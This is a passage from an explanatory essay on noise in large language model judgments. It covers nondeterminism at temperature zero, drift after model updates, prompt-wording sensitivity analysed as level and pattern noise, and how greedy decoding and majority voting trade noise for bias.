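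In one study, GPT-5, a reasoning model, wrote test cases for 43 software requirements in three separate runs. About 96% of the test cases were valid in each run. The number of valid test cases stayed the same across all three runs for 33 requirements and varied for the other 10, so the overall success rate was more stable than the results for individual requirements. The study didn't trace where the reasoning diverged, so its results combine the effects of sampling and diverging reasoning.

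### Variation at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding), so the same input should produce the same output. In 2023, *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* reported that ChatGPT's code still varied at this setting, and called the reason "controversial".

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five hosted models ten times each on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with the temperature at zero and the random seed fixed. On 100 college mathematics questions, GPT-4o never produced the same text in all ten runs. Its final answer stayed the same on 50 questions, and on 44 it was right in some runs and wrong in others. On questions about whether a path returns to its starting point, the final answer stayed the same 99.6% of the time.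 These models are now old, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

Total scores varied less than individual answers did, with the best and worst of ten runs differing by up to 15 percentage points. Most of this variation could come from answers changing independently of one another. If each of GPT-4o's 44 unstable mathematics answers had an independent 50% chance of being correct, its total score would have a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and the best and worst of ten runs would typically differ by about 10 points.

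Atil and colleagues found that longer outputs varied more from run to run, in their final answers as well as their wording. When they ran one of the Llama models on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, its outputs became perfectly repeatable. This suggests that the variation came from the way providers run the models.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect a sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

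A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects how the software splits up long sums, and therefore how it rounds them. This changes the token scores very slightly, which can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost tied for first place.

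To test this explanation, Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 texts were identical. The model wasn't using its reasoning mode, but the experiment shows how a tiny numerical difference can make long texts diverge.

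The fix slows the model down. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software and 42 seconds with the improved repeatable version. LMSYS has since built a repeatable mode into its software, but people who use a hosted model can't change the provider's software.

Batching may not explain all of the variation. In Nicholson's study, the Llama model ran on a local machine that processed one request at a time, yet at temperature zero it still produced two or three different texts per prompt on average. Hosted gpt-4o-mini produced five to seven. The study is small, has a single author, and conflicts with the repeatable local run that Atil and colleagues report, so I put more weight on the Thinking Machines experiment.

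### Background temperature

In *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, Messina and Scotta (2026) express this leftover variation as a temperature. A hosted model's background temperature is the setting at which a perfectly repeatable system would vary as much as the hosted model does at temperature zero.

The researchers had a small reference model answer 200 questions 32 times each at a range of temperatures, and recorded the share of runs that gave the most common answer to each question. They then put the same questions to OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano 100 times each at temperature zero, and looked for the reference temperature that gave the most similar set of shares. The best match was 0.05 with one reference model and 0.10 with another, so they averaged the two to get an estimate of 0.075. Using only the first 30 questions, they estimated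 0.065 for gemini-2.0-flash, 0.015 for grok-3-mini and zero for claude-sonnet-4, which gave the same answer every time a question was repeated.

A background temperature of 0.075 matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. If "7" scores one unit higher than "8", as in the essay example at the start, the software would draw "8" about twice in a million runs. If "7" scores only 0.1 higher, it would draw "8" 21% of the time.

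The estimates may be too low for long answers, because Messina and Scotta stopped every answer at 32 tokens. With that limit, all 1,000 texts about Feynman would have looked identical, and the estimated background temperature would have been zero. The estimates for gpt-4.1-nano also differed by a factor of two between the two reference models, so the method is better at showing that hidden variation exists than at measuring it precisely.

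### Daily drift and updates

For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models over 12,000 questions almost every day from July to November 2024. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured its distance from the model's average answer to that question.

The models' answers fluctuated from day to day even at temperature zero and without internet access. Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers fluctuated more than Claude 3 Haiku's. One day Gemini's answer about recent news on Joe Biden covered his approval ratings and his son's business dealings, and on a later day it covered classified documents and his age. Cen and colleagues ruled out randomness within the models because the temperature was zero, but they couldn't identify the cause. Rounding that depends on the server's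 load would produce this kind of fluctuation, so it seems the most likely explanation.

There were also sudden, lasting shifts. One came on 2 October, when the name "GPT-4o" began to refer to the August version of the model instead of the May version. Another, on 3 September, affected several GPT and Claude models and has no known cause. Before it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically declined to forecast the vote with "It's not possible to accurately predict", and afterwards with "I apologize, but I cannot predict". Two rival companies probably didn't update their models on the same day by chance. They may have reacted to the same event, or the study's own software may have changed. The distances show that answers changed, but not how much a numerical score would have changed.

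Updating a model replaces the judge, so the difference between versions isn't occasion noise. Suppose the old version gives an essay 6 on average and the new version gives it 7. Averaging 100 runs of the new version would give a result very close to 7, but it wouldn't close the gap between versions. If a school's essays happen to go to different versions, the gap counts as noise between judges.

One could instead treat the service as the same judge after every update. The shift would then be a change in the judge over time, but it would be more like an examiner being retrained than having a bad afternoon, because the scores don't return to what they were the next day.

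Users can't always tell which version of a model they are using. The lottery study recorded the model name returned with each answer, but for one of the six models this was just "mistral-large-latest", which doesn't specify a version. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which tests what models say about themselves, treats its stored measurements as the reference for reproducing its numbers, because hosted models change over time.

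### Are runs occasions?

Within one version of a model, run-to-run variance fits the definition of occasion noise. The judge and the case stay the same, and the random draws and server load that change between runs have nothing to do with the merits of the essay being judged. When the model is the only judge, this variance is the only noise. An investigator can measure it by repeating the run and reduce it by averaging the results, as with a person.

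Run-to-run variation in a model has different causes from occasion noise in people. A person's judgments on two occasions are linked by memory, and judgments made on the same day may also be affected by the same mood. Runs in fresh contexts have no shared memory or mood, so once the model, prompt and settings are fixed, sampling makes each run an independent draw. An investigator can therefore repeat a case immediately, without the month's wait that the software consultants needed to forget their first estimates. Averaging two runs also halves the variance from sampling, whereas averaging a person's two guesses may help less because the second may partly copy the first.

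Variation that comes from the server is less certain to be independent between runs. The 1,200 requests in the lottery study were all sent within about three minutes. Runs so close together may take place under a similar server load, so they could understate how much a model varies over a week.

Separate runs also lack the day-wide shifts that can make a person harsh on every case. If a school marks each essay in a fresh context, one unlucky draw won't lower the whole class's marks. That could happen if the school put 30 essays into one conversation, because a harsh comment produced by chance on the first essay would become part of the model's input for the other 29. Such a conversation would be more like a person's marking session than a single run is.

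The human causes of occasion noise mostly correspond to text in a model's context. An asylum judge can't choose to forget the previous two cases, but a model's earlier decisions can affect its next one only if they are in its input. An investigator can delete them, reorder them or submit the same sequence again. The investigator can also control the random draws. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* describes a way to make different models sample with the same source of randomness, which can't be done with two people or with one person on two days.

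Variation between runs is noise if it is unwanted and irrelevant to the case, even if an investigator could replay each run. Suppose a school's marking software receives essays in an arbitrary order and keeps earlier ones in the conversation. The order is irrelevant to the student's work. Its effect on the mark is occasion noise if the judge is the software as a whole, but not if the judge is the model and the case is everything in its input, because a different order then makes a different case. The school should treat the software as the judge, because the student submitted only one essay.

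Long conversations may also add variation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports high unreliability even at temperature zero and attributes it to small differences that compound over tokens and turns.

Runs of a fixed model count as occasions in the error equation, but their variance isn't evidence for or against the model having anything like moods. The closest human parallel is probably the variation that comes from sampling from memory, which also needs no external cause.

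### How removing noise can add bias

With many models, a user can reduce run-to-run variation by lowering the temperature, whereas a manager has no such setting for a federal judge's occasion noise. Lowering the temperature also changes the model's average score.

Suppose a model marks an essay whose true mark is 4, and at temperature 1 it gives 3 with probability 0.40, 4 with probability 0.35 and 5 with probability 0.25. The average mark is

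3 × 0.40 + 4 × 0.35 + 5 × 0.25 = 3.85

The bias on this essay is −0.15, and its square is 0.0225. A single run is off by one mark with probability 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65, so the mean squared error (MSE) is also 0.65. The remainder, 0.65 − 0.0225 = 0.6275, is noise².

At temperature zero the model always gives the likeliest mark, 3. The noise disappears, but every mark is now one too low, so the MSE rises to 1. Temperatures in between trade one kind of error for the other:

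| Method | Bias² | Noise² | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run at temperature 1 | 0.0225 | 0.6275 | 0.65 |
| One run at temperature 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| One run at temperature 0.2 | 0.316 | 0.365 | 0.681 |
| Temperature 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of very many runs at temperature 1 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.0225 |

Averaging and greedy decoding both remove the noise, but only averaging keeps the mean at 3.85.

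Greedy decoding can also reduce error. If the probabilities had been 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, the most likely mark would equal the average, and removing the noise would add no bias. In the original example, if the true mark had been 3, greedy decoding would have had no error, while single runs would have had an MSE of 1.35.

If the model's probabilities are accurate, the true mark among many essays like this one is 3 for 40%, 4 for 35% and 5 for 25%. The MSE across these essays is then 1.35 for greedy decoding, 1.255 for single runs and 0.6275 for the average of many runs. Greedy decoding is slightly worse than a single run, and averaging halves the MSE of a single run.

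When a model reasons before giving a mark, choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't necessarily lead to the most likely mark. Suppose a model opens with praise 40% of the time and then always gives a 5. Otherwise it opens with one of two criticisms, each 30% likely, and then always gives a 3. At temperature zero it opens with praise and gives a 5, even though 3 is the more likely mark overall.

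A school may still prefer greedy decoding because a student who resubmits the same essay should get the same mark. That is a reasonable aim, but it concerns consistency rather than accuracy. The results at temperature zero on hosted models also suggest that marks might still vary between runs.

### Do models have less noise than people?

Nanyang Technological University's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions* summarises a study as showing that models often match human accuracy but not "human noise". Given an identical scenario, the university writes, models repeat their decisions with striking consistency while people vary widely. The experiment measured something broader than occasion noise, although the summary sounds like a direct comparison of it.

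In the main task of *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025), a seller sets a reserve price (the lowest they will accept) between 0 and 100. If the highest bid reaches the reserve price, the item sells for the second-highest bid or the reserve price, whichever is greater. The seller repeats this for 60 rounds with one, four, seven or ten simulated bidders and learns the profit after each round.

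The human data came from 40 participants in earlier experiments at a US university. Feng and colleagues created 40 artificial sellers with each of three models by giving the model the age, gender and field of study of real participants. The figures below cover all 2,400 decisions in each group:

| Sellers | Average profit | Average reserve price | Standard deviation of reserve price |
|---|---|---|---|
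| People | 32.83 | 27.31 | 23.25 |
| GPT-4o | 33.00 | 16.12 | 11.68 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.54 | 23.37 | 8.44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.13 | 18.22 | 7.60 |

The profits are similar, but the people's reserve prices are two to three times as spread out. "Accuracy" here means profit, and Feng and colleagues explain that profit depends mainly on the bids unless the reserve price is very high. Sellers can therefore set quite different prices and earn similar profits.

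The people's standard deviation of 23.25 includes more than occasion noise. It also reflects lasting differences between 40 people, changes as they learned from earlier rounds, and their responses to the number of bidders. People raised their prices to nearly 40 on average with ten bidders, while the models' prices levelled off between 20 and 26 from four bidders upward. The human response to group size is systematic, so it shouldn't count as noise. If the human averages rose evenly from 15 to 40 over the four group sizes, that response would account for about a sixth of the variance.

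The human group also had more judges. It contained 40 people, while each artificial group contained one model given 40 descriptions of a person. Much of the missing variation may be the level noise and pattern noise we would expect to lose by replacing 40 judges with one.

The closest thing to a measurement of occasion noise is a reliability check by Feng and colleagues, who ran each experiment three times and found correlations above 0.99 between runs. If they correlated individual reserve prices, run-to-run variance was less than 1% of the total, and a price typically varied by about one point on the 100-point scale. If they averaged the prices first, the variation on a single decision could be larger. They used a temperature of 1 and found similar price patterns at 0, 0.3 and 0.7, so temperature made little difference in this task.

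The people did the experiment only once, so the study has no matching figure for them. It supports the claim that the artificial sellers behaved more uniformly than a group of people. It can't show that one model is more consistent than one person on the same decision, although the other evidence on human occasion noise makes that plausible for this task.

A second task, in which sellers ordered newspapers before knowing the demand, gave similar results over 30 rounds. The models' orders stayed close to the most profitable quantity, while people's orders varied widely.

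According to the university's summary, models often react more sharply than people to small changes in a scenario. The auction results support this only partly, at best. GPT-4o raised its average price from 2 with one bidder to at least 20 with four, but beyond four bidders people reacted more than any of the models.

Feng and colleagues also tried to make the models behave more like people. They gave each artificial seller the first 30 rounds of a real participant's record and told it to continue in the same way. This roughly doubled the variety of its prices, measured by entropy, but the variety remained below the human level. The increase came from text in the prompt and was measured across rounds, so it doesn't show that the same seller would have made different choices if given the same 30 rounds again.

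## Sensitivity to prompt wording, and whether it is pattern noise

Suppose a model marks two essays out of 10 under two wordings of the same request. In this invented table, each figure is the average of a great many runs, so run-to-run variation has almost vanished:

| | Essay A | Essay B | Wording's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rate this essay from 1 to 10" | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| "Give this essay a mark out of 10" | 7 | 3 | 5 |
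| Essay's average | 7.5 | 4.5 | 6 |

A mark from a single run is the sum of five parts:

mark = overall average + case effect + wording effect + wording-by-case effect + run effect

The case effect is +1.5 for essay A and −1.5 for essay B. The wording effect is +1 for "Rate" and −1 for "Give". The wording-by-case effects are the remainders, as in the sentencing table. Under "Rate", they are −0.5 for essay A and +0.5 for essay B, and under "Give" the signs are reversed.

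The wording effects contribute 1 to the variance. They are level noise, because each wording raises or lowers all its marks by the same amount, as a judge's overall severity does. Only the wording-by-case effects, which contribute 0.25, act like pattern noise. "Prompt sensitivity" covers both, so calling all of it pattern noise would mislabel four-fifths of this variance. If "Give" had produced marks of 6 and 4, there would have been no pattern noise.

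Some surface changes push judgments mostly one way. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had four models judge whether each of 3,822 short answers pointed to one of two people or to neither. The answers were to questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two employees on a double shift lacked stamina. After the researchers added typos and informal spelling, a model's verdict changed from "neither" to one of the people far more often than the reverse, up to 120 times as often. This is largely a shift in level, but it was bigger for topics such as religion and disability, so it has a pattern component too. The typos were in the text being judged, not in the instructions, but they show that surface changes don't always scatter judgments evenly.

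### Who chooses the wording

The labels "level" and "pattern" make sense if each wording belongs to a judge, as when every office in a company writes its own template and keeps using it. One office's template may be harsher than another's overall (level noise) or only on certain files (pattern noise), and a customer's result then depends on which office receives the file.

If employees instead type a new request for every file, the wording can vary even when the model and the file stay the same, for reasons unrelated to the file. The wording effect and the wording-by-case effect then both belong to occasion noise, along with the run effect. A teacher who types one request in the evening and uses it for the whole class is an intermediate case. Her choice of words shifts all of that evening's marks, as a bad mood would.

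The size of a change to a prompt doesn't settle whether its effect is pattern noise. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) tests whether a model's scores stay stable despite typos, line breaks and synonyms in its prompt, but treats a restructured prompt, for example one with the rubric in a different order, as a new measuring instrument. This is sensible, since nobody would expect an examiner to give the same marks under a new marking scheme. But even a typo acts like a lasting trait of the judge if it stays in an office's permanent template.

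### What happens when everyone uses one template

A company can also have everybody use one fixed prompt template. The wording then causes no variance, but its effects become bias and shared case error. The same happens to a model's effects when a company uses only that model.

In the table of two insurance claims, read the two adjusters as two wordings given to one model, and the two estimates of each claim as two runs. The same eight numbers then divide up differently depending on who chooses the wording:

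| Arrangement | Bias² | Shared case error (variance) | Level noise² | Stable pattern noise² | Occasion noise² | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each office keeps one of the wordings | 9 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Every request uses either wording at random | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 16 |
| Everyone uses the first wording | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| Everyone uses the second wording | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

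In the second row, the 4 and the 1 are now counted as occasion noise. The overall bias is 3 and the wording effects are +2 and −2, so freezing the first wording gives a bias of 3 + 2 = 5, and freezing the second gives 3 − 2 = 1. Their squares are 25 and 1.

The wording-by-case effects combine with the shared case errors in the same way. The shared case error is −1 for claim A and +1 for claim B. Under the first wording, the wording-by-case effects are +1 for A and −1 for B, which cancel the shared errors. Under the second, they are −1 and +1, which double the shared errors to −2 and +2, giving a variance of 4.

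The average of 25 and 1 is 13, which equals the old bias² of 9 plus the level noise² of 4. The average of 0 and 4 is 2, which equals the old shared case error of 1 plus the pattern noise² of 1. This works for any balanced table because the wording effects sum to zero, so the cross terms disappear when one averages over the templates the company might have chosen. Picking one template blindly, like picking one model blindly, therefore leaves the expected error unchanged.

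Rerunning the frozen template gives a noise² of 1 in either case, but trying a second wording on the same claims would at least show that the estimates depend on the wording.

Adding more cases under one wording doesn't reduce the error caused by that wording. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) simulates benchmarks whose stated margin of error leaves out the choice of prompt and judging model. As the number of questions grows, the margin narrows but the score is still off by the same amount, so the margin contains the right value less often.

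### Typos, spaces and quotation marks

The measured size of these effects depends on what researchers alter and what they divide the effect by. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from well-known tests in fifteen ways that should not change the right answer. They added typos, split and merged words, put quotation marks or spaces around the prompt, added a persona or an emotional appeal, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the question. A model checked 2,400 questions with the riskiest kinds of alteration and judged that all but five still contained the information needed to answer. It usually agreed with human annotators on a smaller sample.

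These are some of the average accuracies, in percent, over six multiple-choice tests:

| Version of the question | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.6 | 74.0 | 43.5 |
| Typos | 74.4 | 64.7 | 34.2 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 72.2 | 69.5 | 34.1 |
| Quotation marks around the prompt | 76.8 | 73.2 | 21.9 |
| Paraphrase with a new sentence structure | 78.3 | 68.3 | 45.3 |

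Each word had a 50% chance of being altered by a typo, so the second row probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary users' typos. Paraphrasing is closer to what people usually mean by different wording. It made almost no difference to Claude's score, slightly raised Llama's and lowered GPT-5's by more than five points.

Romanou and colleagues then divide the variance of the individual scores, which are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, into three terms:

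1. Average each question's scores over all versions and runs, and take the variance of those averages. This is the difficulty of the questions.
2. Average each version's scores over runs, take the variance between versions of the same question, and average that over the questions. This is prompt sensitivity.
3. Take the variance between runs of one version of one question, and average it over versions and questions. This is run-to-run variation.

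They ran each version only once, so they assume the third term is close to zero and report the other two. By this measure, prompt sensitivity accounts for roughly half the variance in most of the open-weight models (which anyone can download) and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones.

The researchers call these shares upper bounds because they can include variation that wording didn't cause. Suppose a model gets a question right in half of its runs, however the question is worded. With one run for each of 16 versions, it would be right on about eight. The variance of those scores would be about 0.25, and all of it would count as prompt sensitivity even though the wording made no difference. The size of the third term is unknown. The researchers ran Claude at temperature zero, but hosted models can vary even at that setting.

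The second term also combines the wording effect with the wording-by-case effect. The published accuracies can be used to separate the two roughly. Claude's average accuracy has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points over the original and the fifteen altered versions, which contributes 0.02² = 0.0004 to the variance of the individual scores. The total variance is about 0.17, so a prompt share of 25% comes to about 0.04, or a hundred times as much. For Llama 3.1 8B, which lost half its accuracy when quotation marks surrounded the prompt, overall shifts still account for only about 4% of the prompt share. These fractions would be somewhat larger within a single test, because averaging over six tests partly cancels shifts that go in opposite directions.

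Nearly all the measured prompt sensitivity therefore consists of answers to particular questions changing from right to wrong or back. The comparison with pattern noise looks much better on these tests than it did for the two essays, provided that run-to-run variation doesn't cause most of the changes.

On MMLU, one of the six tests, Messing finds that prompt wording accounts for only 2.7% of the uncertainty in the average score, with accuracy between 83.9% and 85.3% under four wordings. In *Brittlebench*, alterations account for more than half of the variance in single answers on the same test. Both results can be right, because changes on single questions mostly cancel out in an average, and because Messing reworded only the instructions and kept the questions and answer format fixed. Wording may therefore matter a good deal to someone who asks a model one question, even if it matters little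 to someone who wants its total score.

Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring. According to *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), Hua and colleagues showed in 2025 that rigid rules for extracting a model's answer can inflate measured sensitivity. If the scoring software accepts only "B" and a new wording leads the model to write "the second option", a right answer counts as wrong. *Brittlebench* describes a related case from a programming test, in which researchers split words in the question and models copied the broken words into their code. The code then failed to run even where the logic was sound.

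### Ten prompts about a plastic bottle

Repeating each prompt many times removes the problem of the single run. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle. They wrote ten prompts and ran each one 100 times on every model. Software scored the ideas for originality from 1 to 5 and counted them. The variance divides up as follows:

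| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Model by prompt | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Runs of the same model and prompt | 10.56% | 33.70% |

Most of the 36.43% is not an effect of wording. All ten prompts set the same task, but five add a strategy to the basic request: one gives an example, one suggests domains to think about, one warns against generic ideas, one asks for step-by-step reasoning, and one begins "You are the most creative person on the planet". Telling a model to avoid generic ideas changes what it is asked to do. The other four are meant as minor variations on the baseline: a rephrasing, a ban on titles and colons, a different order of information, and added spelling mistakes.

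Haase and colleagues publish the average and standard deviation for every model and prompt, so one can repeat the calculation using only the baseline and the four minor variations. The prompt's share of the variance in originality then drops from 36% to about 10%. The model accounts for about 66%, the interaction between model and prompt for 6%, and repeated runs for 18%. For any one model, switching among these five wordings adds slightly less variance than running the same wording again.

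Even 10% is probably too high, because two of the prompt variants include an added request for unusual ideas. The rephrased prompt calls for ideas that "go beyond typical uses", and the reordered one for "inventive, surprising, or resourceful purposes". They score 3.63 and 3.59 on average, against 3.49 for the baseline. The variant that bans colons and the one with spelling mistakes add no such request, and they score 3.51 and 3.48.

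The prompt's small share of the variance in the number of ideas is misleading in the opposite direction, because it understates how much the wording matters. The "most creative person" prompt cut the average number from about 58 to 20. Its share is small because the models differ so much, from 11 ideas on average for Mistral Nemo to 158 for GPT 5.2, and a share of variance depends on what else varies in the study.

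The experiment can't show whether any of this resembles pattern noise, because it has only one case. A prompt that raises originality for plastic bottles might also raise it for bricks and paper clips, which would make it a level effect, or its effect might vary by object. The Polish sentencing exam had the same limitation, with its single offender. The 12.07% for model by prompt describes how the effect of prompts varies across models, not across objects.

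### A perfect score for repeating oneself

Many organizations check an automated marker by running it twice and comparing the scores. This check cannot detect errors that the marker repeats, as Zhu (2026) explains in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. In a pilot, a model scored 20 written answers twice and gave identical scores both times. A reliability coefficient, which measures how much of the variation in scores recurs on a second occasion, is then exactly 1.000. It would also be 1.000 for a model that scored every answer wrongly, as long as it repeated the same scores.

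In Zhu's main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked answers to science questions against lists of ten claims. Zhu had built the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. On the 180 answers with usable output, the model credited 10.4% of the missing claims and rejected only 0.1% of those present. On average it credited 0.46 claims too many per answer, and repeating the run with the same prompt can't reveal this bias.

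Identical repeat scores also don't show that the wording is harmless. Zhu proposes having the model score the same answers under several phrasings of the instructions, and simulates this for a marker that always gives an answer the same score under the same phrasing. The real differences between answers have a variance of about 1, and the phrasing adds 0.177 on average. The reliability of a score from a single phrasing is then 0.865 on average instead of 1.000. Because the data are simulated, this shows that the method can detect an effect of phrasing, but not how large such effects are in real models.

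The simulated phrasing effect is pure level noise, because each phrasing raises or lowers all the scores by the same amount. Subtracting the averages for answers and phrasings therefore leaves no remainder. A real marker that always gave the same score to the same answer under the same phrasing would probably leave some remainder. All of it would be the wording-by-case effect, since there would be no run-to-run variation.

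Three phrasings are too few for a good estimate, though. In 200 simulated studies of that size, the estimates of the variance due to phrasing had a standard deviation of 0.183, slightly larger than the variance itself.

### Wordings have no views

Part of a judge's pattern noise comes from lasting views. A federal judge who considers fraud much less serious than robbery, for example, held that opinion before the interview and will probably apply it to offenders he hasn't met. A prompt's wording differs from a judge because it is part of the model's input, and its effect depends on the model that processes it.

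The error equation requires only that a judge have recurring tendencies, not views, and a model with a fixed template has such tendencies as long as neither changes. Much of the federal judges' remainder also had no known explanation. So it is reasonable to treat a model and template together as a judge, and to count the wording-by-case effects as stable pattern noise when different offices keep different templates. Treating the wording alone as a judge is much less reasonable, because wording that makes one model strict may not make another strict.

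The existing evidence suggests that the effect of a wording mostly doesn't carry over from one model to another. In Messing's analysis of safety ratings, three models judged 141 responses under several wordings. Wording explained less than 0.5% of the variance in the average rating, and the interaction between wording and judging model explained 12.4%. A wording that made one model stricter evidently tended to make another more lenient. For a company that uses only one of those models, the interaction is still a level effect, since it shifts that model's ratings as a whole.

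*LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compares children with models that read images, reports that a prompt casting the model as an expert raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on visual puzzles by 12.7 percentage points but lowered that of a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family by 20.3. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites a result from Cao and colleagues, who ranked prompts by performance on each of several models. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.238, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

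The plastic bottle experiment is a partial exception. The rephrased prompt raised originality in all 12 models, whereas the spelling mistakes raised it slightly in some and lowered it slightly in others. An instruction that asks for something more may well have a similar effect across models because they all respond to its meaning. But such an instruction makes a different request, so it falls outside prompt sensitivity as defined here.

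There is less evidence on whether a wording favours the same cases in different models. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons, using several prompting techniques. They compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils had learned, and split the variance in the squared differences into components. The interaction between prompt and transcript accounted for about 0% of the variance, and the three-way interaction between model, prompt and transcript for 14%. So the lessons that a prompt leads a model to misjudge seem to depend on the model. This is only suggestive, because the prompts differed in more than wording and the analysis broke down squared errors rather than the ratings themselves.

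Better evidence would come from running the same wordings and cases through several models, with repeated runs to separate the effects of wording from chance. If a wording is harsh in itself, its effect should have the same sign in most models, including ones that weren't used to identify it, and an estimate from half of the cases should predict the effect in the other half. Some feature of the cases would have to explain a stable wording-by-case effect, as the type of offence explained much of the federal judges' disagreement. For example, long essays might consistently get one mark less with "Give this essay a mark out of 10" than with "Rate this essay from 1 to 10", in new essays as well as the original ones.

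## Verdicts and judgments that squared error does not fit

A language model often gives a verdict or text instead of a number. It may call an insurance claim fraudulent, choose option C or write a paragraph of advice. The error equation still holds for a yes/no verdict written as a number, but its two terms can no longer vary separately. In the examples below, the judge is a model with a fixed prompt and each run is an occasion, unless people do the judging.

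### Yes and no as numbers

Suppose a claim really is fraudulent, and on each run the model says so with probability p. Score "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The true value is 1 and the average verdict is p, so the bias is p − 1 and bias² is (1 − p)². The variance of a yes/no verdict with average p is p(1 − p), which is noise². Together they give

(1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

The mean squared error (MSE) is therefore the share of wrong verdicts. At p = 0.8, bias² is 0.04 and noise² is 0.16, which add up to 0.20, and the model is wrong 20% of the time. The definitions for classifiers in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Survival Analysis Problems* (2011) reduce to the same two terms in this case.

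A claims adjuster whose estimates average $3,000 too high can have any amount of noise around that average. But for a model's verdict on one claim, the probability p of a correct verdict determines both bias and noise, so they can't be adjusted independently. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers bias² from 0.04 to 0.01 and noise² from 0.16 to 0.09. Noise disappears only when p is 1, which also removes the bias, or when p is 0, which means the model is always wrong.

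If half of the claims are honest and the model also judges these correctly 80% of the time, its average error is −0.2 on fraudulent claims and +0.2 on honest ones. The overall bias is then zero, and the 0.04 becomes shared case error.

### When a vote makes things worse

Software can run a model several times and return the most common answer, a method called self-consistency or majority voting. When p is 0.8, a majority of five independent runs is right about 94% of the time. When p is 0.4, at least three of the five runs must beat the odds, and the probability of that is

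10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.317

Voting has lowered the accuracy from 40% to about 32%. The table compares it with averaging the five verdicts and reporting the result as a probability of fraud:

| Method | Bias² | Noise² | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.8, one run | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| p = 0.8, majority of five | 0.003 | 0.055 | 0.058 |
| p = 0.8, average of five | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.072 |
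| p = 0.4, one run | 0.360 | 0.240 | 0.600 |
| p = 0.4, majority of five | 0.466 | 0.217 | 0.683 |
| p = 0.4, average of five | 0.360 | 0.048 | 0.408 |

At p = 0.4 the vote reduces noise but adds more bias than the noise it removes. With enough runs it would give the same wrong verdict every time. Averaging doesn't change the mean, so it can't raise the expected squared error. A vote moves the mean toward the more common verdict, much as greedy decoding turned an average essay mark of 3.85 into a 3. This helps when the more common verdict is right, and at p = 0.8 the vote beats the average.

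Voting over repeated runs can work at lower accuracy when a question has many possible answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the right answer can win the vote even if the model gives it only 30% of the time, as long as the wrong answers are scattered, for example over seven answers with a 10% chance each. The guide also lists steady improvement with more runs as a property of the method, but this holds only for questions on which the right answer is the most common one.

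Taking a vote over repeated runs can lower a model's accuracy on hard questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, ran two small models at least 64 times on each of 198 graduate-level science questions. A vote of 64 runs was less accurate than a single run on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, so the gains must have been larger than the losses. With Qwen, accuracy fell by 47 percentage points on the worst-affected question and rose by as much as 66 on a few others.

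Agreement between runs didn't reliably show which questions were safe to vote on. On the questions where each model's runs agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Larger models presumably have fewer questions on which their usual answer is wrong, so these percentages probably don't apply to them. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports the same general pattern, in which voting helped on easy questions and was neutral or harmful on hard ones.

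### Domingos's decomposition

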